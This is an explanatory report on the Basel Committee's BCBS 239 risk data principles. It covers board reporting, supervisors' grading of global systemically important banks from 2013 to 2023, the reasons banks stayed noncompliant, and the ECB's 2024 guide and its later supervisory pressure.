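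Paragraph 60 requires a forward-looking assessment, with forecasts or scenarios for key market variables and their effects on the bank. This client pays the bank a fixed rate on its derivatives, so when market rates fall, those payments become more valuable and the client owes the bank more at market prices. A director who combines the figures in the better entry can see that the proposed sale may not be enough. If the bank sold the bonds and rates then fell by one point, the exposure would be about €850 million, still €50 million over the limit until the repayment in September. The director could then ask for a larger reduction, which someone who had read only "Stress impacts are contained" would have no reason to do.

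Paragraph 24 also requires early warnings of possible breaches. With correct data, the bank should have warned its directors as the exposure approached €800 million, when they could still have prevented the breach by refusing a new loan. The value of such warnings depends on the scenarios that staff choose, and those at UBS in 2007 were optimistic. The Basel Committee's draft guidelines call for senior management to approve the scenarios and, where applicable, for the board to review and challenge them.

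### Principle 9: clarity and usefulness

Under Principle 9, a report must be clear, concise and suited to its readers. The wording of the poor entry conceals what happened. "Utilisation was somewhat elevated" means that the client is over its limit, and "data remediation exercise" means that the bank corrected an error that had hidden the breach. A director from outside banking may not know that "OBS" stands for off-balance-sheet. The better entry uses ordinary words and starts by stating that the board has a decision to make.

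Paragraph 67 also requires an inventory of risk data items that refers to the concepts used in the reports, so that "exposure" means the same thing in the credit report and the stress test.

Supervisors expect a bank to check periodically with the recipients of its risk reports that the information is relevant and that its amount and quality suit their decisions. The ECB requires the bank's top governing body to confirm regularly that internal risk reports are meaningful, balance figures with explanation, and contribute to sound decisions.

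### Principles 10 and 11: frequency and distribution

Principle 10 lets the board and senior management decide how often they receive reports. They should consider how fast a risk can change and how much the report contributes to their decisions. The ECB, however, expects a bank's top body to receive the results of the bank's own assessment of its capital needs at least quarterly.

Reports must come more often in a crisis. Paragraph 71 requires all critical reports on credit, market and liquidity positions to be available within a very short time, and some figures may be needed the same day. If the construction company missed a payment while the bank was selling its bonds, a monthly figure would be too old to help the people managing the sale. Paragraph 70 requires a bank to set how quickly it must produce each report, both in normal times and in crises, and to test routinely whether it can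 do so.

In its newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), the Basel Committee reported that some banks still have significant difficulty producing timely, accurate and complete reports on unexpected questions, particularly during crises. It suggested that they practise producing such reports in good times. The Committee drew on meetings with supervisors and the industry and did not give the number of banks affected.

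Principle 11 requires a bank to get risk reports to the right people while keeping them confidential, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a bank decides to stop lending to a construction company and to sell the company's bonds. Its loan officers must learn immediately that they can't lend the company more, but if news of the bond sale leaked, other investors might sell first and push down the price. The bank could tell the loan officers only about the lending stop and restrict the sale plan to the directors, the senior managers and the traders who will carry it out. The bank must also confirm periodically that recipients get their reports in time.

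### The board's duties as a reader

BCBS 239 also gives directors duties. Under paragraphs 31 and 64, the board decides what risk reports it needs and must make sure it asks for and receives the relevant information. It must know what prevents the bank from adding up all its risks in those reports, and whether the bank complies with the Principles. If the reports do not meet its needs, paragraph 65 requires it to alert senior management and to say whether the reports strike the right balance between detail and summary, and between figures and explanation.

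In the example, the directors could require every report to list all clients over their limits or within 10 percent of them. After learning of the missing guarantee, they could ask which other registers do not feed the risk database. They could also tell management that the report showing €580 million did not meet their requirements, and ask for a list of known gaps with each future report.

These duties weaken Robert Rubin's defence that a board would lack the detail to track Citigroup's mortgage securities. Under paragraph 64, a board may leave the detail to others but must still decide which totals and warnings it wants to receive.

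However, directors cannot ask about a register they do not know exists, or tell from a well-written report what it leaves out. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the parent companies of American banks. Its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) says that boards oversee senior managers but are "inherently disadvantaged" because they depend on them for information. The draft described effective directors as also seeking information outside routine meetings, for example from staff below the chief executive's direct reports and from supervisors. The final version, *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (February 2021), kept this advice and added that effective boards review complaints, including reports from whistleblowers. These sources can alert directors to problems that management has missed or left out.

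### Boards with too much to read

A board can also receive too much information. The Federal Reserve warned in 2017 that boards that do not actively manage what they receive can be "overwhelmed by the quantity and complexity of information". The warning drew on a review of board practices over several years and on discussions with independent directors. Those directors had an interest in lighter duties, but the Federal Reserve also found fault with its own demands. It identified 27 of its supervisory letters for possible change, which together contained more than 170 expectations of boards. It also found that many boards spent significant time on tasks outside their core responsibilities, which may have left less time for setting strategy and holding managers to account.

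When the Federal Reserve issued the final guidance, it revised 12 of the 27 letters, made nine inactive and kept six unchanged, as the law firm Mayer Brown reported in *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021). The guidance applies to the boards of large financial institutions, including domestic bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It says an effective board tells senior managers about problems with the volume, structure, content or quality of the information it receives. Directors may read summaries of policies and plans if these contain enough detail and context for an informed decision. They also help set the agenda, so that when they discuss a plan to enter a new business, they also hear whether risk managers and internal auditors think the bank can control that business.

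The Basel Committee had reached a similar view in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which instructed managers and risk staff to "avoid voluminous information", according to the copy published by Better Regulation. The Committee's 2026 draft calls for risk information that is "prioritised, concise, and fully contextualised", and the board decides whether it needs more or less. The Committee also reported in *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) that it had cut the volume of its own guidance by about 75 percent while trying not to add or change expectations. It planned to finalise the text in the second half of 2026.

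Asking managers to shorten board reports makes the board more dependent on them, because they choose what to leave out. In 2017 the Federal Reserve proposed sending most of its findings about a bank's faults to senior managers. The board would receive findings for action only if they concerned its governance responsibilities or if managers had failed to fix the fault. This would save directors time, but they would have to rely more on executives to report accurately on problems in their own work.

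### Complete and clear at once

Principle 9 requires reports to be easy to understand yet comprehensive enough for informed decisions, and a bank must normally achieve both. This is difficult because detail takes space. The better entry above has about 200 words, almost four times as many as the poor one. If the bank had forty problems of this size, describing them all this way would take 8,000 words before the report covered any other risk.

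Under paragraphs 62 and 63 of BCBS 239, the higher a report goes in the bank, the more it should combine the figures and the more explanation in words it will need. Reporting policies should recognise that the board, senior managers and risk committees need different information.

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Credit officers for construction | Every loan, derivative, bond and guarantee, updated daily |
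| Senior managers | All clients above €500 million, with reasons for large changes |
| The board's risk committee | Clients over or near their limits, and total lending by industry and region |
| The full board | Breaches that need a decision, the largest concentrations, and the bank's overall position against its risk appetite |

Under this arrangement, the full board might receive two or three entries like the one above and leave the other problems to its risk committee. Directors can also trust a summary more easily if they can check it. Under Principle 6, a bank should be able to "drill down" from combined figures to the detail, so a director who doubts a total could have someone trace it to individual clients.

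The method works only if the bank chooses sensible rules for what to pass up. Suppose it has lent €6 billion to forty construction companies in one region, and each company is within its own limit. If the bank passed up only breaches, the board's report would leave out these loans. If it passed up only industry totals, the report would show the €6 billion but leave out another client that was €150 million over its limit. A board needs to know about both, which is why paragraph 58 covers concentrations as well as limits.

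Replacing figures with explanation also gives more influence to the people who write the explanation. Shorter, clearer versions of UBS's optimistic 2007 reports would have misled readers just as much. Paragraph 62 calls for an "appropriate balance" between data, analysis and explanation but does not define one, so directors have to judge whether they see enough of the underlying figures to question the interpretation.

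### What the Principles leave open

The Committee prescribes no template, page limit or order of topics for board reports. When the Principles appeared, the Financial Stability Board was developing a common data template for authorities to collect information from the largest institutions, but boards got no equivalent. Paragraph 59 lets banks set reporting requirements that suit their business and risks, and supervisors must then be satisfied with their choices. This freedom makes sense because a bank that mainly trades securities needs a different report from one that mainly lends to households. But examiners have no standard form to compare reports against, and two examiners could reasonably disagree about whether the same report is clear.

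BCBS 239 does not require an executive to certify in writing that a report is accurate. It also does not require the board to respond to a recommendation or record why it rejected one, but the bank must report on the progress of any measure the board agrees to.

The Committee also doesn't require the report to include dissenting views. Suppose the head of corporate lending thinks the construction company is sound and opposes the bond sale, while a risk manager thinks the bank should sell some of its loans as well. The better entry contains only the chief risk officer's recommendation and still complies with the Principles, which would also allow a sentence on each of the other opinions. Other guidance partly makes up for this. The Basel Committee wants the chief risk officer to be able to meet the board without executive directors present, and the Federal Reserve describes effective boards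 as encouraging diverse views in their meetings. Both depend on someone raising the disagreement in person or a director asking about it.

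## How supervisors rate compliance, and what the ratings show

Directors depend on the bank's own staff to tell them whether its risk data are sound, so the Basel Committee asked supervisors to check. Principle 12 requires supervisors to review periodically whether a bank complies with the eleven Principles for banks. Under paragraph 75, they should do this in their regular examinations, and may add thematic reviews, which look at one issue across several banks. They can draw on the work of a bank's internal and external auditors, or require further work from internal auditors or independent experts. Under paragraph 77, they should test the bank in normal conditions and in a crisis, including a sudden sharp increase in business.

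The Basel Committee collects the results for the G-SIBs. Its seven progress reports, published between December 2013 and November 2023, are the fullest public record of how far these banks comply with the Principles.

### Methods of assessment

The Basel Committee reported that in 2019 almost all supervisors used banks' self-assessments in forming their own view. A bank knows its systems better than any outsider, but it also has a reason to judge them kindly. In the 2022 assessment, the Committee found that banks tended to take a more positive view of their compliance than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for several rounds while still running multi-year programmes to repair data faults across the bank. Most of these banks read the Principles narrowly and treated their wider data problems as separate.

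In an off-site review, examiners work from documents such as risk reports, organisation charts, committee minutes and plans for data projects, which makes it easy to compare banks. However, the examiners read the same reports as the directors, and the reports can mislead both. In the invented example of the construction company, an examiner who had only the first report and a well-written data policy would have had no reason to doubt the €580 million figure.

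On-site inspectors can check a report against the bank's own records. If they picked the construction company, they could ask every department for its contracts with it and add up the amounts themselves, which would reveal both the guarantee and the second spelling of the client's name. They have time to do this for only a few clients, so what they find depends on which ones they choose. In a deep dive, examiners apply similar scrutiny to a single topic, such as the bank's exposure to its trading partners.

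Fire drills test what a bank can produce under pressure. Suppose a supervisor asks on Monday morning for the bank's total exposure to twenty construction companies by Tuesday evening. The bank has to find, combine and check the data, then send the answer. The supervisor notes how long this took and which subsidiaries failed to reply, and can compare the total with the bank's regular returns. Some supervisors have also considered having the bank's internal auditors certify the answer. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, set such a drill for one bank. The bank's executive in charge of BCBS 239 told the trade publication Risk.net that the "acid test" was how well and how fast the bank produced its numbers (*Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239*, 2018).

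A bank can pass a drill by sending a wrong answer on time. The bank in the example could have sent €580 million within the hour, and a supervisor with no other source would have accepted it. A correct answer doesn't prove that the systems work either, because staff may have put it together by hand overnight. When regulators asked for detailed figures more often during the pandemic and other recent crises, some banks went back to compiling reports by hand, and the Basel Committee doubted they could keep this up through a long crisis. A supervisor therefore learns more from a drill if inspectors also look at how the bank arrived at its answer.

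Two banks with the same grade may have faced quite different examinations. Only some jurisdictions use fire drills, and only a few work with external auditors. Many supervisors concentrate on a bank's most important risks, and some spread the assessment over several years, starting with Principles 1 and 2.

### The four grades

Supervisors grade each bank from 1 to 4 on each of the eleven Principles.

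| Grade | Meaning | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fully compliant | Nothing, since its present systems and processes achieve the Principle's objective |
| 3 | Largely compliant | Minor actions |
| 2 | Materially non-compliant | Significant actions |
| 1 | Not adopted | Everything, since the bank has not adopted the Principle |

In the Committee's 2020 report, banks with a 3 or 4 on governance had written down who was responsible for data at each stage, had independent staff validate the process regularly, and in some cases had tied bonuses to data goals. Failings included inconsistent customer codes within one bank, the kind of fault that hid €250 million of derivatives in the example. Some banks had no data dictionary for operational risk. Others had automatic checks that detected errors but let the faulty data through.

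The Committee sets no number of errors that separates "minor" from "significant" actions, so supervisors have to use their judgement. If only the derivatives desk used its own spelling of clients' names, an examiner might give the bank a 3 on Principle 2. If every department did so, a 2 would be more likely. Banks objected early on that the Principles were not specific enough, as Davidson reported in *Banks falling behind on Basel risk data principles*, though they also wanted supervisors to be more flexible. Holger Harreis, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told Risk.net that the metrics for compliance "are not concretely pre-defined". An anonymous executive at a Swiss bank said of the supervisors, "I don't think they have a clue".

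Supervisors also adjust their expectations to the bank's size, business and risks. They may accept a manual process for household lending, where risks change slowly, and reject the same process for a trading desk. Two banks rated 3 may therefore have different systems. A rating of 2 does not necessarily mean that a bank has broken the law, because some jurisdictions have never written the Principles into their own rules.

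Under paragraph 74 of BCBS 239, supervisors should also judge whether the Principles achieve their purpose. The grades record only how far a bank has put the Principles into practice, so a bank with a 4 on every Principle could still make bad decisions.

### What banks forecast and what supervisors found

Banks rated their own compliance for the Basel Committee's first three progress reports, and supervisors have rated it since the March 2017 report.

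| Report | Period assessed | Who assessed the banks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2013 | Banks | 10 of 30 expected to miss the January 2016 deadline |
| January 2015 | 2014 | Banks | 14 of 31 expected to miss it |
| December 2015 | 2015 | Banks | Account of how banks were preparing for the deadline |
| March 2017 | 2016 | Supervisors | 1 of 30 had fully complied by the deadline |
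| June 2018 | 2017 | Supervisors | 3 of 30 fully compliant |
| April 2020 | End of 2018 | Supervisors | None of 34 fully compliant |
| November 2023 | June 2022 | Supervisors | 2 of 31 fully compliant |

A third of the banks expected trouble meeting the deadline, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS progress report in adopting principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013). The Committee suggested from the start that some of the others had rated themselves too favorably, as Culp wrote in *Risk aggregation and reporting challenges intensify for banks*. A year later, the number of banks expecting to miss the deadline had risen from 10 to 14, as Flanagan (2015) reported in *Banks' Risk Management Seen as Lagging*. When the data firm Markit asked 29 banks the same question, only 17 percent, or about five, said they would meet it, according to Risk.net's *Big banks expect to miss Basel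 risk data deadline* (2015).

The Basel Committee's *Third progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015) appeared two weeks before the deadline. When supervisors then rated compliance, they found that one bank had complied in time, although 17 of the 31 banks in the January 2015 report had not expected to miss the deadline. Markit's figure of five was much closer, perhaps because banks speak more freely to a data firm than to their supervisors.

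Banks' later forecasts of when they would fully comply were no better. In March 2017, according to the trade paper Investment Executive, one more bank expected to comply shortly, 24 around the end of 2018 and four later. With the bank that already complied, that would have made 26 fully compliant banks by about the end of 2018, but supervisors found none. By then the banks had new dates: 23 of 34 expected to comply fully by the end of 2020, and six more by the end of 2021. In June 2022, two of 31 complied fully. The groups of banks differ slightly between reports, but not nearly enough to explain these gaps.

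Principle 2, on data architecture and IT, has been the most persistent weakness since banks rated themselves lowest on it in 2013. In the 2017 report, more than half of the 30 banks were largely or fully compliant with each of the other Principles, according to Digital Finance Analytics' *Basel Committee's Adverse Assessment of G-SIBs Risk-Reporting Practices Is Credit Negative*. Nine banks were still materially non-compliant with Principle 2 at the end of 2018. The Committee blamed banks' difficulties with accuracy, timeliness and adaptability partly on their old, unaligned systems.

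Supervisors also completed the survey for the June 2018 report (Basel Committee, 2018). The report found that three banks were fully compliant and that some banks had regressed. Two banks that had complied with the Principles on completeness and on distribution in 2016 were materially non-compliant a year later, Risk.net reported. In the 2020 report, the average grade rose on every Principle and no bank received a 1, the lowest grade, on any of them, but the number of fully compliant banks fell from three to none.

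Both results can be true because a bank is fully compliant only if it earns a 4 on all eleven Principles. Suppose 80 percent of banks earned a 4 on each Principle, and grades on different Principles were independent. Then about 9 percent of banks (0.8^11), or about three out of 31, would earn a 4 on all eleven. In reality the grades are linked, since poor systems damage both accuracy and speed, so more banks would probably pass on all eleven. But the number of fully compliant banks is still a poor guide to how close the typical bank is to compliance.

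The ECB's thematic review of 25 banks, which began in 2016, came to a similar conclusion. Risk.net reported that the review found no bank fully compliant and called the overall level of compliance "unsatisfactory". Mondaq's *BCBS 239* (2018) compared the ECB's findings with the Committee's report from the same summer and found the similarities "striking". This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the banks that the ECB supervises are also in the Committee's sample, so both reports partly reflect the ECB's opinion of the same banks.

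### The grades of June 2022

For the November 2023 report, national supervisors assessed 31 banks using a common template. Two banks received a 4 on every Principle, and no Principle received a 4 at all 31 banks. Grades had generally improved since 2017, but the changes since 2019 were mixed.

| Principle | Average grade, 2019 to 2022 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, governance | Slightly lower | More banks with a 4, but also more with a 2, and one bank fell to a 1 |
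| 5, timeliness | Lower | More banks with a 2, fewer with a 4 |
| 7, accuracy of reports | Lower | More banks with a 2, fewer with a 4 |
| 4, 6 and 9, completeness, adaptability and clarity | About the same | More banks with a 2; fewer with a 4 on Principle 6 |

The result for governance shows that banks' ratings were moving apart. In a hypothetical group of ten banks, two are rated 4, seven are rated 3 and one is rated 2 in 2019, for an average of 3.1. By 2022, three are rated 4, four are rated 3 and three are rated 2. The average has slipped to 3.0, and a supervisor who saw only that figure would miss both the bank that rose to a 4 and the two that fell to a 2. In the real sample, one bank's supervisor judged that it had not adopted the governance Principle at all, ten years after its publication, although the bank had held a higher grade in the previous assessment.

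The accounting firm PwC calculated that the average grade across all Principles rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, according to Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*. The average would rise by that much if about ten of the 341 grades (31 banks times eleven Principles) went up by one step and the rest stayed the same.

Although only two of the 31 banks complied fully, most had a 3 or a 4 across the Principles. By the Committee's definition, a bank with a 3 needs only minor actions to comply in full. Quoting only the two fully compliant banks gives the impression that the other 29 ignored the rules.

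That definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, in which the Committee refers to "the significant work remaining at most banks" and describes old systems, manual processes and underfunded programmes. Part of the explanation may be that a bank can have a 3 on most Principles and a 2 on the one that costs most to fix. A bank with a 2 on data architecture and a 3 on the other ten Principles still has years of work ahead of it. Some examiners may also have given a 3 where the evidence supported a 2. The Committee published the share of banks at each grade for each Principle, but not the full set of grades for any one bank, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

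### Comparing one year with another

A lower grade can mean that a bank got worse or that its supervisor examined it more closely. Suppose a bank's systems did not change between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 examiners read its policies and gave it a 3 on timeliness. In 2022 they ran a fire drill, in which the bank took three weeks to produce figures that should have taken two days, and gave it a 2. The second grade is more accurate, but it lowers the average even though the bank did not get worse.

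The Basel Committee acknowledges this possibility, writing that some of the variation might come from more intrusive methods in certain jurisdictions and from weaknesses that the pandemic and other crises had exposed. In 2020 it had said that some supervisors had refined their expectations with experience. It also said that the three fully compliant banks had lost that rating partly because of closer analysis and a wider scope of work at the banks themselves. Harreis likewise told Risk.net that supervisors raise their expectations when they see better practice elsewhere. A bank may therefore have to improve to keep its grade.

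Stricter examination probably does not explain all the changes in the ratings, because it should make top grades rarer, yet more banks earned a 4 on governance and on data architecture in 2022 than in 2019. Some banks had very likely improved, while others had either got worse or lost grades they had not deserved. To tell which banks had got worse and which had been rated too highly, supervisors would have to put the same request to the same banks every few years and publish how long each answer took and how many errors it contained.

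Changes in the sample also distort comparisons. The 2020 report covered 34 banks, four of them Chinese. The list for 2022 has no Chinese banks and adds Toronto-Dominion. For its comparison with 2019, the Committee used 30 banks, the number left without the four Chinese banks, though its footnote on the changing totals mentions only newly designated banks. This keeps the comparison within the 2023 report fairly consistent, but the 2020 and 2023 reports cover different groups of banks. For example, if the 30 banks had averaged 3.0 and the four Chinese banks 3.5, the average for all 34 would have been about 3.06. Removing the four would then have lowered the average by 0.06, twice the rise that PwC calculated.

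The Committee names the banks in its sample but does not reveal their grades. Supervisors usually give banks their results privately, by letter or in meetings, partly because they treat a bank's compliance as confidential. This may make banks more open with their examiners, but it also prevents researchers from checking whether the grades predict later problems. Credit Suisse, for example, was among the 31 banks assessed on data from June 2022 and needed an emergency takeover by UBS in March 2023. A low grade on timeliness or governance would suggest that supervisors had spotted a weakness that mattered, while a high one would raise doubts about the grades.

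Without the banks' names, it is also hard to tell whether supervisors in different countries grade alike. Risk.net reported that an executive at a Swiss bank believed the three fully compliant banks of 2017 were all American. Neither the Federal Reserve nor the one bank he named would comment. The ECB found no fully compliant bank among those it reviewed. If the executive was right, American banks may have had better data, or American examiners may have been easier to satisfy. To find out, American and European examiners would have to grade the same banks.

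### After the 2023 report

The Basel Committee (2023) said it would continue to monitor the banks' progress. According to Kutler, it had published seven detailed reports up to 2023, but only a newsletter between then and April 2026. In that newsletter, dated 6 January 2026, the Committee gave no grades but described data lineage as still challenging for banks, because old systems are scattered and the lineage records have to be updated whenever those systems change. The latest published grades for the largest banks therefore describe them as they were in June 2022.

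The ECB has kept up more pressure on the banks it supervises. In its priorities for 2025 to 2027, quoted by Kutler, it acknowledged improvements but complained that "some banks have still not addressed major shortcomings". Consultants at EY, whom Kutler also quoted, listed targeted reviews, on-site inspections and annual questionnaires among the ECB's planned activities. The questionnaires could give supervisors a more regular series than the Basel Committee's reports, which appeared up to three and a half years apart. But if banks supply the answers and nobody inspects the systems behind them, the questionnaires have the same weakness as the early progress reports.

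## Why banks stayed noncompliant and how supervisors responded

More than six years after the deadline, supervisors found only two of 31 global systemically important banks fully compliant. The Basel Committee blamed old computer systems, underfunded projects, inattentive boards and plans that kept growing. Banks complained that supervisors had not made clear what they wanted. Both are partly right, but neither explains why boards let the work slip for so long. A likely reason is that the work was expensive and banks faced little penalty for delaying it.

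### Old systems, small budgets and growing plans

Connecting a large bank's systems takes years because a change to one affects many business areas and subsidiaries. The Basel Committee found that plans for this work often changed or slipped, and that several banks had not worked out how much their projects depended on one another. Suppose the bank in the construction company example decides to give every client a single code. The derivatives desk cannot store the code until its new trading system is ready, and that system is two years late because the same programmers are also replacing the loan system. Until then, the bank's reports depend on an employee matching names by hand in a spreadsheet, even though the project has a plan, a budget and a manager.

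At many banks, programmes to meet the principles were often underfunded and too narrow, and directors and senior managers paid them too little attention. Some banks' leaders did not know enough about the data faults to fund repairs or put anyone in charge of them. Bad data can keep a board unaware of such faults. If a report wrongly shows that a client is €220 million below its limit, it gives directors no reason to pay for a better client database.

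Banks also seldom know what poor data cost them. The ECB noted in its 2024 guide that they rarely record such losses systematically. If the construction company went bankrupt, the bank would book a credit loss without noting that it might have lent the company €200 million less if the total had been right.

Many banks delayed completion by expanding their BCBS 239 programmes, which had begun with risk data, to cover more subsidiaries, newer kinds of risk, and financial and supervisory reports. The Basel Committee counted this expansion among the reasons for delay. But in the same report it recommended a wide scope, covering all material subsidiaries and business lines, and reports to investors and supervisors as well as to the board. A bank that follows this advice will need longer than one that reads the Principles narrowly.

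Some banks hoped that new technology, including artificial intelligence, would trace their data and replace manual work. The Committee had seen little effect by 2023 because many banks lacked the reliable data that such tools need.

### The banks' side

The ECB consulted on a draft of its guide between July and October 2023 and received 308 comments, many of them requests to clarify its terms. In the draft, the ECB told banks to deal with the main faults within a "reasonably short time frame", and the European Banking Federation asked how long that was. The ECB answered that it would judge each case by the severity and duration of the faults and by the bank's situation and record.

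KBC Group, a Belgian bank, and the European Association of Co-operative Banks asked what would count as proof of progress and suggested a catalogue of controls or a report on data quality. The ECB replied that a bank could provide documents on the arrangements described in the guide, and that inspectors would explain further if necessary. The European Savings and Retail Banking Group asked for more detail on the priorities, but the ECB declined because more detailed rules might not suit every bank.

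The complaint has some merit. A bank that does not know its deadline, or what evidence will satisfy its examiner, can easily spend money on the wrong things. When supervisors answer case by case, two banks with the same fault also cannot tell whether they are being treated alike. But unclear wording does not excuse the basic faults. Even without a definition of "reasonably short", a bank should know that it needs to record each client under one name and that a monthly report should not take 40 working days.

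Banks can also say that the requirements changed. KBC argued that banks with shortcomings should get their data on financial risks right first. Reclaim Finance, a campaign group, wanted the ECB to push banks to collect climate data, especially on coal, oil and gas companies. The ECB replied that the guide already covered climate risk wherever it was material, and it let each bank decide what to work on first. A bank that had spent the years after 2013 building a database of loans and trades might now have to add, for instance, which of its borrowers' buildings are in flood zones.

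Supervisors accept that part of the argument. The Basel Committee wrote in 2023 that adopting the Principles is "not a static process", because banks and their business keep changing. However, Principle 6 requires a bank to adapt to new requests, so a bank with good systems should find each new demand easier to meet than the last. Changing demands are hardest on banks that create a new spreadsheet for every request.

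Banks and supervisors agree that improving data is expensive. The ECB wrote in its guide that it takes a large investment and that big repair projects can go wrong, but it thinks banks still focus on this cost rather than on the benefits of removing old faults.

### What supervisors can do under Principles 13 and 14

Under Principle 13 of BCBS 239, supervisors should have and use tools that make a bank correct its faults effectively and promptly. Paragraphs 78 to 82 describe these tools, which range from an order to fix the problem to limits on the bank's growth.

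Under paragraph 79, a supervisor can require repairs, examine the bank more intensively, demand an independent review by an outside party such as an external auditor, or impose a capital add-on. The add-on falls under Pillar 2 of the Basel rules, which lets a supervisor require an individual bank to hold more capital than the general minimum. The Committee intended it both to reduce risk and to give the bank an incentive. The extra capital can absorb losses that faulty figures have hidden, and because shareholders' money is expensive, the bank has a reason to fix its data so that the requirement is lifted.

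Under paragraph 80, supervisors should be able to limit a bank's risks or the growth of its business when poor data seriously weaken its risk management. In the example, the supervisor could forbid new lending to construction companies until the bank had checked all their names and guarantees. Paragraph 81 lets a supervisor delay a new venture or acquisition until the bank's plans ensure that it can combine the new data. Under paragraph 82, supervisors should set a timetable for every order to fix a fault, and should have procedures for requiring stricter or faster action if the bank does not do enough.

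Principle 14 asks supervisors in different countries to cooperate. A home supervisor oversees the whole group, and host supervisors oversee its subsidiaries abroad. Suppose the register of guarantees belongs to a subsidiary in Singapore. The home supervisor may notice that the group's total for the construction company is too low, but the Singapore supervisor is better placed to inspect the register. Under Principle 14, the two should share what they know, including any legal obstacles to moving data across borders, and avoid reviewing the same thing twice.

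The Principles alone give no one the power to punish a bank. Where a country has not written them into its own rules, a supervisor needs another legal ground to do so, such as the bank's general duty to manage risks soundly.

### Which tools they used

The Basel Committee compared the measures available to the supervisors of the 31 banks with those they had used, and found that supervisors mostly chose the milder ones.

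| Measure | What it means for the bank | Use, according to the 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up letter | It must respond to the supervisor's findings | Common |
| Independent review | It must have its risk data checked, usually at its own expense | Common |
| Closer supervision | It faces more questions and examinations | The main one among the other measures |
| Capital add-on | It must hold more capital until the supervisor is satisfied | Very rare |
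| Limits on its business or on payments to shareholders | It cannot grow, or distribute profits, as it planned | Very rare |

The Committee noted that supervisors rarely used the stronger measures "despite the lack of progress by several banks". It recommended that they consider capital add-ons, restrictions and fines for banks that had made too little progress on serious, long-standing faults.

Suppose the people who set a bank's budget are deciding whether to repair its risk data. The bank has €300 billion of risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total against which supervisors measure its capital, and the repairs would cost €200 million a year for five years. Responding to a supervisor's follow-up letter would take some staff time. The largest fine in the ECB's *Published sanctions and statistics* is €24.5 million, which the Central Bank of Ireland imposed on the Bank of Ireland in 2021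 for a governance breach. That would pay for only about six weeks of the repairs.

A capital add-on of half a percentage point would require another €1.5 billion of capital. If shareholders expect a return eight percentage points above the interest on the debt their money replaces, the add-on would cost €120 million a year, or €600 million over five years. The bank would have a financial reason to start the repairs early, because each year of delay would add to the cost. This incentive would be weaker at a bank that already held far more capital than it needed.

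The calculation leaves out the losses that better data would prevent, which may well exceed the cost of the repairs. But banks rarely measure those losses, so a budget committee would know the cost but not the benefit. The cost would also appear in this year's accounts, while the benefit might come after the committee's members had left.

This explanation fits the record, but the record can't prove it. Supervisors rarely used strong measures, so there are few cases to show whether they work. Supervisors may also have had good reasons to hold back. A capital add-on does not replace an old trading system, and a limit on growth may hurt a bank that is honestly trying to improve.

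### The ECB's guide of 2024

The ECB began with reviews and letters. Progress on governance, data architecture and IT stalled after its review of 25 banks, so in 2019 it wrote to all the banks it supervises directly, urging them to make substantial improvements in good time. It later judged their progress generally insufficient. In the 2023 Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the ECB's annual grading of each bank, risk data was the worst-rated part of internal governance.

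The ECB concluded that the root causes of noncompliance were weak leadership and weak project management, so these are the first and last of the seven areas in the guide it published in May 2024.

| Area | What the ECB expects |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities of the management body | Its members answer for the quality of risk data, and one or two of them put the rules into practice |
| Scope | The rules cover all material subsidiaries and risks, the main models, and financial and supervisory reports |
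| Data governance | Data have owners, a central office sets policy, and independent staff check the results |
| Data architecture | The group uses consistent definitions and can trace its data |
| Data quality | The bank measures errors, records them and sets dates for fixing them |
| Timeliness | Reports arrive early enough for the bank to react |
| Implementation programmes | Plans have targets, milestones, enough money and regular progress reports |

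The ECB uses "management body" to mean the people who direct a bank and those who run it, whether they sit on one board or two. It had observed that putting one or two executive members of this body in charge of the data rules made the rules easier to introduce and kept leaders' attention on them. If no one is named, each member can assume that another is watching the data.

After the appointment, the whole body must still approve the rules, set and monitor measures of data quality, and deal with delays in the repair programme. Its members need training if they do not know enough about data and IT to understand the bank's main risks. The European Savings and Retail Banking Group had described the other six areas as appropriate, but not this one. In practice, a chief risk officer may be responsible for the data without controlling the budget of the trading desk that enters them, so the appointment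 depends on the support of the chief executive and the other members.

The ECB's guide recommends applying the same data rules to financial accounts and supervisory returns, which BCBS 239 leaves out. The wider scope makes sense because a bank uses the same loan record in the board's report, the annual accounts and the return to the supervisor, but it also makes each bank's programme larger.

The guide's limit of 20 working days for regular reports applies in normal times. In a crisis, the ECB expects a bank to answer unexpected requests with data down to individual customers, for both a subsidiary and the group, without delays caused by scattered systems or manual work.

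The ECB says the guide explains existing law and adds no new requirements. That law is the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which requires each member state to write rules on sound governance and risk management into national law. The ECB uses BCBS 239 as its benchmark of good practice.

The last chapter describes what happens to banks that do not improve. Supervisors first give the bank specific requirements with deadlines. If the bank does not meet them, or if supervisors find material breaches such as wrong figures for key risks, they can respond with enforcement measures, sanctions and capital add-ons, among other steps. The ECB can also reassess whether the responsible members of the management body are suitable and, in severe cases, remove them. Reassessment and removal directly affect the people who decide on the budget, whereas shareholders bear the cost of a fine.

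### The ECB's pressure up to late 2026

Eighteen months after the guide, the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* described progress as still slow. The average SREP score for risk data had not improved in 2025. Inspections between 2022 and 2024 and targeted reviews in 2024 had found the familiar weaknesses in IT, accuracy and governance, including too little involvement by management bodies.

In December 2024 the ECB's Supervisory Board approved a strategy for monitoring all the banks under its supervision. The review that began in 2016 had covered only 25. The new strategy started with the accountability of management bodies and was to move on to data quality and IT architecture. If a bank does not improve, supervisors follow a set process for escalating the case. For the most serious and complicated faults, the ECB planned inspections to check whether banks had fixed them.

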